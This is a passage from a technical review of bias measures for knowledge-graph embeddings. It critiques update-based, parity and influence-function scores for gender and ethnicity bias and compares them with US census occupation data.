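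Some of the top occupations, such as nun and baritone (the most male, at 0.132), are gendered by definition or nearly so. Fisher and colleagues informally separate these from occupations that "we may wish" to be neutral, such as banker, engineer and nurse. They don't give a fixed list because the right answer depends on the application. That is fair, but it means a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether 0.121 for banker is worse than 0.132 for baritone.

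For FB3M with ComplEx, the occupations with the highest male scores include detective (0.163), trumpeter (0.161) and gangster (0.146). Those with the highest female scores include nun (0.167), fashion model (0.153) and nurse (0.152). Memoirist also scores as female (0.148), although the graph has 35 male memoirists and 30 female ones. Men are a large majority in the graph, so an occupation that is nearly half women has far more women than one would expect.

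Fisher and colleagues also trained TransE on FB3M, which allows a comparison of two models on the same data. Twelve of the twenty most female occupations are the same under both, including nurse, fashion model and socialite. Only four of the twenty most male occupations are the same (baseball umpire, trombonist, mafioso and statistician), probably because the graph has many occupations with almost no women, and small differences between models are enough to reorder them. Whether an occupation scores as male or female therefore seems more reliable than its rank. The size of the score is even less reliable, since Keidar and colleagues later found that it varies widely between models.

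### Jewish and African American as seed terms

The same procedure works for any two values of a relation, but it compares only two groups at a time. For ethnicity in Wikidata, Fisher and colleagues contrast "Jewish" with "African American", so a positive score means that an occupation becomes more plausible as a person's vector moves towards "Jewish" and away from "African American". Opinion journalist (0.217) and rabbi (0.206) lead the Jewish list, which also includes entrepreneur (0.108) and economist (0.104). The African American list starts with Canadian football player (0.217) and American football player (0.180), and includes jazz musician (0.101) and rapper (0.094) further down.

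Fisher and colleagues single out "publisher", which scores 0.122 towards Jewish even though the graph has 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. They take this as evidence that their method finds biases that a simple count would miss. Of the 20 occupations on the Jewish list, 14 have more African American holders than Jewish ones. Stage actor is a more striking case than publisher, with 50 Jewish holders and 406 African American ones.

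But the two groups are of very different sizes. As a footnote in the paper says, Wikidata has 1,588 people with the ethnicity "Jewish" and 16,280 with "African American". Dividing by these totals changes the picture:

| Occupation | Score towards Jewish | Jewish holders | African American holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 0.122 | 16 (1.01%) | 18 (0.11%) |
| Entrepreneur | 0.108 | 50 (3.15%) | 66 (0.41%) |
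| Restaurateur | 0.089 | 1 (0.06%) | 21 (0.13%) |
| Stage actor | 0.074 | 50 (3.15%) | 406 (2.49%) |

In this graph, a Jewish person is about nine times as likely as an African American person to be a publisher. The score for publisher contradicts the raw counts but agrees with the shares, and a comparison of shares, such as Bourli's data score, would have found the same thing without an embedding. Of the twenty occupations on the Jewish list, restaurateur is the only one whose score contradicts the shares as well as the counts, and the graph has just one Jewish restaurateur.

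The contrast between these two seed terms also probably reflects both country and ethnicity, because African Americans are nearly all American, while the Jewish people in Wikidata may come from any country. That would help explain why gridiron football comes first on one list.

The paper's appendix has similar lists for religion and nationality. Many of the highest scores are true by definition, such as Catholic priest for Catholicism against Islam (0.361) and muhaddith, a scholar of the sayings of Muhammad, for Islam against Catholicism (0.240). Others are not, such as editor for Catholicism (0.261) and "terrorist", which Wikidata records as an occupation, for Islam (0.066).

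### What the formula reduces to

Fisher and colleagues average over every human in the graph so that the result doesn't depend on any particular person. This is unnecessary with their score functions, because the result is the same for every person. They don't say this, but it follows from their formulas.

For TransE with a dot product, the preference for "male" over "female" is

m = (person + gender) · male − (person + gender) · female = (person + gender) · (male − female)

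The gradient of m with respect to the person is simply male − female. It is the same for everybody, so every person moves by the same vector, α (male − female). The change in the score for an occupation is then

change = (new person + has profession) · occupation − (person + has profession) · occupation = α (male − female) · occupation

The person has cancelled, and so have both relations.

For example, let male − female be (2, 0), engineer (0.5, 1) and nurse (−0.4, 1), with a step size of 0.01. Every person then moves by (0.02, 0). If someone's vector plus "has profession" is (3, 1), the score for engineer rises from 2.50 to 2.51. For someone at (−1, 2), it rises from 1.50 to 1.51. Both people's scores change by +0.010 for engineer and −0.008 for nurse, and averaging over ten million people would give the same two numbers.

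Fisher and colleagues almost certainly scored with a dot product, as their text states and the derivation assumes. *PyTorch-BigGraph* (Lerer, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the program they used for training as pairing TransE with a cosine instead, and with a cosine the person would not cancel. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so two people's scores could differ by at most 2, and the printed gaps between the Obamas go up to 8.66. The program may also add the relation to the occupation instead of to the person, but that would shift every occupation's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Anyone with the original vectors could confirm which score was used by checking whether the change for banker varies at all from person to person.

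The multiplicative models also lose the person, because their scores are linear in the head entity. For DistMult the change is

change = α Σₖ (maleₖ − femaleₖ) · genderₖ · professionₖ · occupationₖ

where "profession" stands for the relation "has profession". ComplEx gives the same expression with complex numbers:

change = α Re(Σₖ (maleₖ − femaleₖ) · ḡₖ · professionₖ · ōₖ)

Here g is the gender relation, o is the occupation, and the bars flip the sign of the imaginary part, as before. In both models, the relations remain in the formula and act as weights on the dimensions.

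Those weights can reverse the direction of the bias that a plain projection finds. Suppose that in a DistMult embedding male − female is (1, 1), the gender relation is (1, 1), "has profession" is (1, −1) and engineer is (1, 2). The plain dot product of male − female with engineer is 3, which would suggest that engineer leans male. Weighting the terms by "has profession" gives 1 − 2 = −1, so moving a person towards "male" lowers the score for engineer by 0.01. Fisher and colleagues are therefore right that a bias test for these models should use the score function.

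### Models that score by distance

The original TransE uses a distance, and there the person does not cancel so neatly. The easiest case is the squared distance, −‖person + relation − tail‖². The gradient is then 2 (male − female), again the same for everybody, and the change works out as

change = 4α (male − female) · (occupation − person − has profession) − 4α² ‖male − female‖²

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, derived essentially this result and noted that it resembles a projection. They keep the person in the formula because they want a bias score for each individual. They average only over people who hold the occupation, so the averages for nurses and engineers involve different people.

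Fisher and colleagues average over all humans for every occupation. The terms with the person and the relation are then the same for nurse as for engineer, and they cannot affect the ranking. Take the vectors from the earlier example, and two people whose vectors plus "has profession" are (0, 0) and (1, 1):

| | Engineer | Nurse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at (0, 0) | +0.0384 | −0.0336 | 0.0720 |
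| Person at (1, 1) | −0.0416 | −0.1136 | 0.0720 |
| Average | −0.0016 | −0.0736 | 0.0720 |

The changes differ between the two people, but the change for engineer is higher than the change for nurse by the same amount for both. So the average change ranks occupations by (male − female) · occupation, as a projection does, but its zero point is different. Engineer is on the male side of the projection, yet its average change is slightly negative, which would count as female. With squared distances, the sign of a score therefore depends on which people are in the graph, and most people in Wikidata are men.

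With the ordinary, unsquared distance, which Bordes and colleagues proposed and Bourli used, the gradient depends on the person's position, and so does the effect of the step. For example, if male is at (1, 0), female is at (−1, 0) and both relations are zero, the score for engineer rises by 0.009 and the score for nurse falls by 0.008 for the person at (0, 0). For the person at (1, 1), both scores fall by 0.009, so the difference between the two occupations nearly disappears. An average over all humans therefore combines effects that vary from person to person, and its ranking may differ from the projection's.

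Bourli's experiments suggest that the two measures do differ in this case. Using TransE on FB13, Bourli correlated each measure with the popularity of the occupations. For occupations leaning towards Catholicism, the correlation was 0.58 for the projection and 0.00 for the update-based score. For those leaning towards Judaism, the correlations were 0.45 and −0.16. The measures differed much less for nationality, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.04 for American occupations and −0.32 and −0.21 for British ones.

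Bourli counts the link to popularity as an advantage of the projection, arguing that popular occupations have more biased vectors. That seems doubtful, since a score that rises with popularity could just be measuring popularity. The difference between the two measures may come from the distance formula, but it may also arise because the projection score is an absolute value and the update-based score has a sign. Bourli does not correlate the two measures with each other.

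### How much separates the score from a projection

For TransE with a dot product, which gave the main Wikidata results, the two measures differ only by a constant factor and a sign. Bourli divides male − female by its length and drops the sign, whereas Fisher and colleagues multiply it by 0.01 and keep the sign. If Bourli kept the sign, both measures would rank the same occupations in the same order, from most male to most female.

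This partly undoes the original argument against borrowing tests from word embeddings. Distance from a person to an occupation is still a bad measure, but when the score is a dot product, projecting an occupation onto male − female gives exactly how much the model's score changes as a person moves along that line. Fisher and colleagues in effect justify the projection in a way that Bolukbasi and colleagues could not, since word embeddings have no score function for people and occupations. Bourli's complaint that the update-based score takes too long on graphs with millions of people also becomes less important, because one subtraction and one dot product per occupation would be enough.

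This measure also shares the projection's weaknesses, including its dependence on vector length. Banker may outscore priest because its vector is more closely aligned with male − female or only because it is longer, and the printed results don't show which. Lerer and colleagues mention a mechanism that could produce differences in length. If training draws its false triples uniformly at random, a model can do well just by giving common entities higher scores, and a dot-product model can do that by making their vectors longer. To counteract this, their program draws half of the false triples according to how common the entities are. Popularity can't fully explain the scores in any case, since baritone has the highest male score and only 44 holders.

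The length of male − female also matters when comparing scores from different seed terms. Canadian football player scores 0.217 on the ethnicity contrast and nun scores 0.174 on gender. This doesn't show that the embedding ties football more closely to ethnicity than it ties nuns to gender, because "Jewish" and "African American" may be further apart than "male" and "female".

The step size α also has no natural value. Fisher and colleagues write that with TransE the result is independent of α. That is true of the ranking, but the scores are proportional to α, so doubling the step from 0.01 to 0.02 would have doubled banker's score to 0.242. Dividing the printed score by 0.01 gives about 12.1 for (male − female) · banker. Judging whether that is large would require knowing how far apart men and women typically are along this line, which the paper does not report.

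The update-based score also can't be used to check whether debiasing has worked. With a dot product, hard debiasing automatically sets the score to zero for every occupation, as it does the projection, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies to both.

Averaging over people would be worthwhile if the measure used probabilities instead of raw scores. Fisher and colleagues compare raw scores, but they train the model on probabilities, and the effect of a step on a probability depends on the probability the model already assigns. Suppose that engineer and nurse are the only two occupations, and that the step changes their scores by +0.010 and −0.008 as before. For someone equally likely to be either under the model, the probability of engineer rises by 0.45 percentage points. For someone who is already 99% likely to be an engineer, it rises by only 0.02 points. An average of these changes over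 a whole graph would give most weight to the people whose predicted occupation a change of gender could alter.

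## Scanning every relation in a graph with three measures

Fisher and colleagues, like Bourli, chose in advance which groups to compare, usually men and women. Keidar and colleagues object that this choice can be biased, because people test the relations they already suspect. A person's occupation might depend on something less obvious, such as a ZIP code or a given name, and nobody would notice. They propose scoring every relation that describes people, then letting the user decide which ones need debiasing.

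A scan could also help find the source of a bias. If a relation scores high in every embedding of the same graph, the bias probably comes from the data. If it scores high in only one, the bias more likely comes from the embedding method.

### From vectors to a table of scores

Keidar and colleagues tested TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE on two graphs, FB15k-237 (a small subset of Freebase) and Wikidata5m (a much larger subset of Wikidata). They trained most of the pipeline themselves but used pre-trained embeddings for Wikidata5m.

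Two of their three measures compare predictions, so they trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from the person's vector. For FB15k-237 they used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to choose among the five most common professions and "other". For Wikidata5m the classifier chooses among ten professions and "other". The main text describes this classifier as a random forest too, but according to the appendix they finally chose a small neural network.

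On FB15k-237 the forest is right about half the time. If every class counts equally, its accuracy is 33–36%, compared with 17% for guessing. The Wikidata5m classifier does better, at 44–61% on the same basis. The bias scores therefore reflect both the embedding and a fairly weak classifier.

The first measure is the demographic parity gap, summed over all the professions:

score(group) = Σ |share of the group given the label − share of everyone else given the label|

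This sum ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier labels 50% of a group as actors, 30% as writers and 20% as "other", and the figures for everyone else are 40%, 30% and 30%. The sum is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half the sum is the share of the group whose labels would have to change for the two distributions to match, here 10%.

The second measure is another gap summed over the professions. Keidar and colleagues call it "predictive parity" and describe it as a comparison of precision, but their printed formula conditions on people's true professions, so it measures recall. If the program follows that formula, the published scores are recall gaps.

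The third measure is the update-based score, which needs no classifier. For a relation with many values, such as nationality, the program scores each value separately and takes a plain average. It leaves out values that appear fewer than ten times in the test data.

### Different rankings from the same vectors

For FB15k-237, Keidar and colleagues report the three most common relations:

| Measure | Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
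|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| | Languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| | Nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| "Predictive parity" (recall) | Gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| | Languages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| Update-based | Gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
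| | Languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| | Nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

Demographic parity ranks nationality first and gender last in all four embeddings. The update-based score ranks gender first in TransE and DistMult, languages first in ComplEx and RotatE, and nationality last in three of the four. Keidar and colleagues recommend looking into nationality because it has the highest scores "in all embeddings", but this is true only of the two measures other than the update-based score. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the update-based results are mixed, and suggest that this measure is more sensitive to the embedding method because it uses the model's own score function.

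The update-based score for gender is about 150 times as high in TransE as in RotatE. The score has no fixed unit, so this ratio doesn't mean that TransE is 150 times as biased. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that the score is suitable only for comparisons within one type of embedding. Even within one type, some differences are tiny, such as 0.077 against 0.076 in DistMult.

The measures also seem to cover different professions. In TransE, the highest gender score for a single profession is 0.037, for cinematographer on the male side. The overall score of 1.566 is more than 40 times as high, so it is probably a sum over dozens of professions, although Keidar and colleagues don't say so. The random forest distinguishes only five professions. If soldiers and models are not among the five, both count as "other", and any gender difference between them disappears. This may partly explain why gender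 scores so low on demographic parity.

In ComplEx, every profession leans towards England when England is contrasted with the United States, with scores ranging from 0.0012 for production sound mixer to 0.0047 for architect. When English is contrasted with Hindi, every profession leans towards Hindi. Much of the ComplEx score for these two relations may therefore be a shift that all professions share, and such a shift does not affect which profession the model ranks first for a person.

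ComplEx may also have trained badly. In link prediction, it ranked the right answer first 18.3% of the time and in the top ten also 18.3% of the time. So it almost never ranked the right answer second to tenth, which suggests a fault in the training or the evaluation.

The four embeddings agree more on individual professions than on the totals. Mathematician is among the five most English professions in all four. Cinematographer is among the five most male, and model among the five most female, in all but ComplEx. In TransE, the English list includes biologist and physician, while the American list consists of television director, television producer, screenwriter, radio personality and actor. Keidar and colleagues suspect that a historical stereotype explains the difference. Another possible explanation is that Freebase has more entries for American entertainers than for English ones.

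### High scores that follow from what a relation means

On Wikidata5m, Keidar and colleagues report six relations and only the two classifier-based measures. The ranges below cover the four embeddings:

| Relation | Demographic parity | "Predictive parity" (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Position played on team / speciality | 1.11–1.26 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Sport | 0.64–0.78 | 0.0 |
| Given name | 0.51–0.63 | 0.09–0.11 |
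| Country of citizenship | 0.52–0.55 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Languages spoken | 0.46–0.57 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Place of birth | 0.47–0.52 | 0.02–0.08 |

Position played on a team has by far the highest demographic parity score, but this isn't unfair, because a goalkeeper is a football player or something very similar. If a classifier labels all goalkeepers as football players, and only 10% of everyone else, the football player profession alone contributes 0.9 to the score. The other professions together contribute another 0.9, for a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. A perfect classifier would score about the same. Keidar and colleagues accept this and say a user might reasonably leave the position and sport relations as they are.

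The score for position played compares people who play one position with everyone else and doesn't involve gender. Kraft and Usbeck misread this result in their survey, where they describe position played as the relation most consistently biased by gender.

Keidar and colleagues argue that the low "predictive parity" scores of position and sport show why several measures are useful. The argument fails for position, because its score is the highest or joint highest of the six relations in three of the four embeddings. For sport, the zeros may only mean that there was nothing to compare. Measuring a recall gap requires people who truly hold a profession both inside and outside the group, and there may be hardly any football players whose recorded sport is not football. If the program returns zero in such cases, a missing comparison looks the same as equal recall. This could also explain the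 zeros for languages on FB15k-237, which would otherwise require almost identical recall in every profession under four separately trained embeddings.

The remaining relation, given name, is the only one Keidar and colleagues suggest debiasing, since a name should not normally affect someone's occupation. But a name is also evidence of gender, country and generation, and the scan cannot separate these. Nor could it have tested gender directly, because Wikidata5m has only 384 gender facts about its 1.5 million people, according to Schwertmann and colleagues. Given name may therefore be a proxy for gender here.

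Automatic selection is seriously limited because a program can score only the relations in its data, whereas a researcher studying gender would quickly notice that it was missing. Keidar and colleagues also report only the most common relations, so neither set of results includes ZIP codes, their own example of something a researcher might overlook.

### Averaging over many small groups

Gender has two large groups in FB15k-237, while nationality has many groups of very different sizes. In a plain average, a nationality with ten people counts as much as one with a thousand. Schwertmann and colleagues point out that Keidar and colleagues do not discuss how this affects the interpretation of the score.

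Small groups push the average up. In a group of ten, chance alone makes the mix of labels differ from everyone else's, and because the measure uses absolute values, an accidental excess in one group can't cancel an accidental shortage in another. Suppose a classifier is equally likely to give anyone each of six labels, whatever their nationality. The true score is then zero. The expected score, if everyone else is a very large group, depends on the size of the nationality:

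| People in the group | Expected score from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

The plain average for these three nationalities is 0.27, close to the 0.28–0.36 that Keidar and colleagues report for nationality. For two genders with 1,000 people each, chance would produce only about 0.08. Nationality could therefore outrank gender even if the classifier treated all nationalities alike. Keidar and colleagues don't report the group sizes, so it is unclear whether this happened on FB15k-237.

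Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the general problem. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and calculated six summaries of the differences between groups. All six overestimated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. For one of them, the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

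expected variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

A researcher can estimate the last term and subtract it. Lum and colleagues tried a version of this correction on a model that predicts income from census data. Before the correction, recall seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. Afterwards, they could no longer rule out that recall was equal across the groups.

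Recall gaps are noisier than demographic parity gaps when groups are small, because recall uses only the people who truly hold a profession. If a nationality has ten people and only one is an actor, its recall for actors is either 0% or 100%. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a similar pattern for an occupation classifier trained on small samples. The variance was about 0.01 for the demographic parity gap and 0.1 to 0.2 for the recall and precision gaps.

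Weighting each group by its size would reduce the noise. In the example with three nationalities, the average would fall from 0.27 to 0.07. But the largest nationality would then have 90% of the weight, and a real problem affecting a small nationality would barely change the average.

### Scores without a threshold

Keidar and colleagues offer their scores as a guide and leave the user to decide which relations to debias. They cite a concern that debiasing can turn into censorship, and hope that numbers will make the decision less arbitrary. The scores do help, but the decision is still partly arbitrary because the user has to choose a measure and an embedding. On FB15k-237, someone who chose the update-based score with TransE would start with gender, while someone who chose demographic parity would start with nationality.

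They also admit that they have no threshold above which a relation counts as biased. They suggest that a significance test might provide one, but warn that a carelessly chosen threshold could introduce new biases.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) develops a test of this kind for the demographic parity gap. It uses a standard large-sample formula when there is enough data and a Bayesian calculation when there isn't. If a model gives half of all people an unfavourable prediction, a group of ten needs at least nine such predictions before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the model gives 90% of all people an unfavourable prediction, no group with fewer than 35 people can show a significant disadvantage, even if every member receives one. A scan would also need to correct for the number of tests, because 50 nationalities and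 six professions give 300 comparisons, of which about 15 would be significant by chance.

A yes-or-no test discards the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that keeps part of it by counting only the distance between zero and the nearest end of the confidence interval. A gap of 12 percentage points with an interval from 4 to 20 counts as 4, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 26 counts as 0 because the interval includes zero. Averaging these values over nationalities would remove most of the inflation from small groups. However, a small group that the model does treat differently could also score zero because it has too few people to show the difference. No significance test would help with the relation "position played on a team", where the gap is real but harmless, and someone still has to recognise that.

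## Prediction-error gaps compared with the US census

Most of the evidence for the bias scores so far is that they look plausible or match the graph. Du and colleagues also compared their scores with outside data, the proportions of men and women in US occupations. Kraft and Usbeck found no other study of graph embeddings that did this. The highest correlation was 0.67, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that their scores validly measure gender bias.

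### Errors for women and for men

Du and colleagues trained TransE on FB5M, another subset of Freebase. They kept the occupations that at least 400 people hold, provided these include both men and women. Their scores use the model's error on a true triple, which is the squared distance from the landing point to the tail:

error = ‖person + profession − occupation‖²

Here "profession" is the vector for the relation. The group score compares the average errors for the women and men who hold an occupation:

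group score = mean error for women − mean error for men

A positive score means that the model links men to the occupation with smaller errors, so the occupation leans male. Du and colleagues give six examples:

| Occupation | Group score | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.0865 | 3,110 | 78 | 98% |
| Engineer | 0.0626 | 3,761 | 113 | 97% |
| Singer | 0.0146 | 17,260 | 13,155 | 57% |
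| Animator | −0.0170 | 1,342 | 235 | 85% |
| Model | −0.0311 | 1,595 | 5,876 | 21% |
| Nurse | −0.0977 | 36 | 466 | 7% |

Apart from animator, the scores are in the same order as men's share. Kraft and Usbeck write that the gender ratio was "not predictive" of the score, which is too strong. Even with animator included, the rank correlation for these six occupations is 0.94, although Du and colleagues may have picked them as clear examples. Du and colleagues themselves say that the ratio has a great impact but is not the only decisive factor.

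Animator is still puzzling, since it leans female although 85% of the animators are men. One possible explanation is that the men's positions are more spread out than the women's. A group's mean squared error is the squared distance from its average position to the occupation, plus the group's variance. Suppose the occupation is at 0 on a line, two women are at 2, and two men are at −3 and 3. The men's average position matches the occupation's, but their mean squared error is 9, while the women's is 4. The score is 4 − 9 = −5, which counts as female.

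In the simplest case, training puts an occupation at the average position of everyone who holds it. If p is men's share and D is the distance between the average man and the average woman, the first part contributes

p²D² − (1 − p)²D² = (2p − 1)D²

So this part reflects which gender is in the majority. For animators, 2p − 1 is 0.70, which pushes the score towards male. The total can be negative only if the male animators are considerably more scattered than the female ones. This could happen if the men come from more countries and periods, or more often have a second occupation. Du and colleagues don't report the spread, and real training also uses corrupted triples, which can move an occupation away from the average. Still, a negative score need not mean that the vectors associate animation with women.

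### Changing one person's gender

The group score can't isolate the effect of gender, because male and female engineers also differ in other ways. Du and colleagues therefore define a second score for one person in one occupation. They imagine changing only that person's gender in the graph, retraining the whole embedding, and comparing the errors:

individual score = error if the person is female − error if the person is male

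A positive score again means the occupation leans male. One training run takes about 40 minutes, so retraining once for each of the 30,415 singers would take more than two years. Du and colleagues instead use an influence function, a shortcut that estimates the change in the vectors without retraining.

In a trained model, the triples' pushes on a vector roughly cancel out. Removing one triple leaves a small unbalanced push, and the vector moves until the remaining pushes balance again. The influence function estimates this movement by dividing the unbalanced push by how firmly the other triples hold the vector. To estimate the effect of changing someone's gender from female to male, the program adds the effect of removing the female triple to the effect of inserting the male one.

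For TransE, Du and colleagues found a simple expression for this firmness. For each person it is roughly L, the person's number of links minus the average number of links per entity in the graph. The approximation treats each vector separately and ignores how a movement of one vector affects the others. The individual score then becomes

individual score ≈ 4 (male − female) · (occupation − person − profession) ÷ (L × number of triples)

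The same dot product appears in the update-based score when the model uses squared distances, but L is new. If two engineers have the same dot product but L is 10 for one and 100 for the other, the first has a score ten times as high. This makes sense because changing one fact has less effect on a vector that many other facts constrain. The update-based score uses the same step size for everyone, so it probably overstates the effect of gender on people with many links.

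Without a correction, the formula would give the wrong sign to the score of anyone with fewer links than average. If the average is 10, for example, L is −5 for someone with five links. Du and colleagues prevent this by adding a positive constant to every L, so the results for people with few links depend heavily on the size of that constant.

For journalists, the individual and update-based scores correlate strongly. Many journalists have a positive update-based score but an individual score near zero. Du and colleagues attribute this to the large number of links these journalists have.

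The individual score measures the effect of changing a person's gender triple while everything else stays the same. Du and colleagues describe it as causal for that reason, but the person's other triples can also indicate gender. A nun relabeled as male, for example, is still recorded as a nun, with the same given name and religious order. Clues like these let Fisher, Mittal and colleagues' network predict gender even without the gender triples. The effect of the gender triple alone may therefore be much smaller than the effect of everything in the graph that depends on gender.

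### The facts with the most influence

Du and colleagues also used the shortcut to estimate how the group score for an occupation would change if they removed a given triple. Most of the influential triples directly state someone's profession. For singer, the profession relation and its inverse account for 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would make the score more male, and 78% of the top 1% in the other direction.

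Triples about women mostly push the score towards female, and triples about men push it towards male. Triples about people with many links have almost no influence. The vector of a famous actor has to fit hundreds of facts, so it fits each one less closely. Du and colleagues suspect that this also gives it less effect on the vector for "actor". A group score may therefore depend more on obscure people than on famous ones.

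Part of this pattern follows from the approximation. It treats each vector separately, so only triples within two steps of an occupation can influence its score. The method could not detect a more distant influence, for example from the universities where engineers' teachers studied.

To check the approximation, Du and colleagues removed the most influential triples in batches of 500, up to 5,000, and retrained the model each time. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation above 0.95 for every occupation. A high correlation was likely anyway, because each test removed more triples than the one before, and two quantities that both change steadily with the number removed will nearly always correlate strongly. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the changes. For mathematician, the plotted predictions reach a change of roughly 0.17, but the actual scores changed by only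 about 0.05. Du and colleagues also tested only removals, so the check doesn't directly cover the gender changes behind the individual score.

Removing influential triples lowered the group score much more than removing random triples from the whole graph. But random triples are a weak comparison because most have nothing to do with the occupation in question. Removing random triples about that occupation would have been a better test of how well the influence function selects triples.

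The other method adds fictional people of the minority gender, each with only a gender and the occupation. Du and colleagues added half the difference in size between the two groups, or about 215 men for nurses. The score for physicist fell from 0.0216 to 0.0022, but the nurse score only changed from −0.0980 to −0.0916. Together with the animator result, this is good evidence that the group score depends on more than the gender ratio.

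### The correlations with the census

For the outside comparison, Du and colleagues used census data on the gender distribution of US occupations in 2018. They converted each occupation's distribution to log odds, the logarithm of men's share divided by women's share. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women has log odds of 0, one with 90% men has 2.2, and one with 90% women has −2.2. They then matched the census categories to the Freebase occupations by hand, sometimes pairing several categories with several occupations.

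To get one individual score per occupation, they tried two kinds of average. A plain average counts every holder equally, so for nurses it mostly reflects women. The alternative averages men and women separately and adds the two results. The correlations with the census were as follows:

| Score | Plain average | Men and women averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Update-based | 0.470 | 0.590 |
| Individual | 0.480 | 0.610 |
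| Group | not applicable | 0.668 |

All five correlations are statistically significant. The kind of average affects the correlation much more than the choice between the first two scores. Averaging men and women separately raises it by 0.12 or 0.13, while taking account of people's links raises it by only 0.01 or 0.02, though the links may still matter for individuals.

Du and colleagues don't give the number of occupations, but their correlations and p-values imply about 40. With 40 occupations, the 95% confidence interval for the group score's correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.81, so it is unclear whether the group score matches the census better than the other two.

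The size of the correlation is typical of similar work on text. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the gender association of occupations in a word embedding and UK employment figures. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compares the Google News embedding with US employment shares for 2015. The shares explained about 50% of the variation in the embedding's scores, a correlation of 0.71. The corresponding figure for Du and colleagues' group score is about 45%. A perfect match would be unlikely because Freebase includes people from many countries and periods.

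Du and colleagues omit the most important comparison, which is with simpler measures. They did not test how well the census correlates with the share of men in each occupation in FB5M, or with the projection of each occupation onto male − female. They dismiss the projection on theoretical grounds, because TransE is trained on link prediction and not on similarity between vectors. Without these baselines, nobody can tell what the group score adds. If the share of men reached a correlation of 0.80, the group score would match real employment less closely than the graph it came from. A correlation of only 0.50 would suggest that the embedding had captured information about real employment from the other facts in the graph.

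A correlation also doesn't depend on where zero is. If every group score rose by 0.1, all six occupations in the table would lean male, yet the correlation would still be 0.668. Garg and colleagues checked the zero point for word embeddings. In the Google News embedding, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women had a score close to zero. But in embeddings of American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990, such occupations were consistently closer to the words for men. That shift seems a better candidate for social bias than the correlation, because the employment figures can't explain it.

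### What agreement with employment establishes

Du and colleagues conclude that the significant correlations indicate the "validity" of their scores for measuring gender bias. The correlations show that the scores partly track the labour market, but not that the scores track stereotypes or unfair treatment.

If a graph recorded only the gender and occupation of every American worker in 2018, the log odds of men in each occupation, counted directly from the graph, would correlate perfectly with the census. By Du and colleagues' test, this count would be the best possible measure of gender bias, even though it only copies the employment statistics. An accurate record of who does which job would pass the test as easily as a measure of prejudice, and probably more easily.

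Other researchers use the same kind of data in the opposite way. *Gender bias in machine learning* compares texts with official UK labour statistics and treats a departure from the statistics as the sign of bias. Among technicians and associate professionals, for example, the odds of a male reference were 4.32 times as high in the texts as in the workforce. Employment figures are also still a common benchmark for language models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares models' assumptions about gender with the 2025 US figures for 15 occupations. Such comparisons are informative, but researchers need to say in advance whether agreement counts as good or bad.

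The group score could also be meaningful without census data. Das and Soni, like Schwertmann and colleagues, count lower accuracy for one group as a harm, and that harm doesn't depend on employment figures. But the group score measures distances, and a larger distance doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose a female engineer has an error of 0.9 for engineer and 1.5 for every other occupation, while a male engineer has 0.8 for engineer and 0.7 for actor. The group score for these two is 0.1 towards male, yet the model gets the woman's occupation right and the man's wrong.

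The best defence of the census comparison is that employment is partly a product of stereotypes, so a measure of stereotypes should correlate with it. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, a work on choosing materials for psychology experiments, gives two reasons for treating gender ratios as a measure of stereotypes: people absorb stereotypes when young and choose occupations partly on that basis, and those who choose against the stereotype may face a social or economic penalty. On this view, a correlation near zero would have cast doubt on the bias measure.

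This defence is correct but incomplete. The scores passed a test they could have failed, but beliefs and employment are so closely related that passing is weak evidence of which one a score reflects. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared people's estimates of the share of women in different occupations with actual figures, mostly from UK statistics. For the 205 occupations with reliable figures, the correlation was 0.849. If the same held for Du and colleagues' occupations, a score with a correlation of 0.668 with employment could have any correlation from 0.17 to 0.96 with what people believe.

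The estimates were also less extreme than the facts. In *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016), the fitted line predicts an estimate of 29% for an occupation in which 10% of workers are women. Gygax and colleagues warn that accurate beliefs aren't necessarily harmless. If people think that women are worse at mathematics, they may assume that mathematicians are men, and the same belief may discourage girls from becoming mathematicians. The assumption about mathematicians would then be accurate partly because the belief about ability had helped to make it so. Neither employment figures nor people's estimates of them can show how often this happens.

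### Separating stereotypes from employment

The two readings predict different scores for occupations where people's beliefs about the gender split differ from actual employment, such as barber. Garnham and colleagues found that people overestimated men's share of barbers by more than 50 percentage points. The score should therefore place barber well towards the male side if it follows stereotypes, but not if it follows employment.

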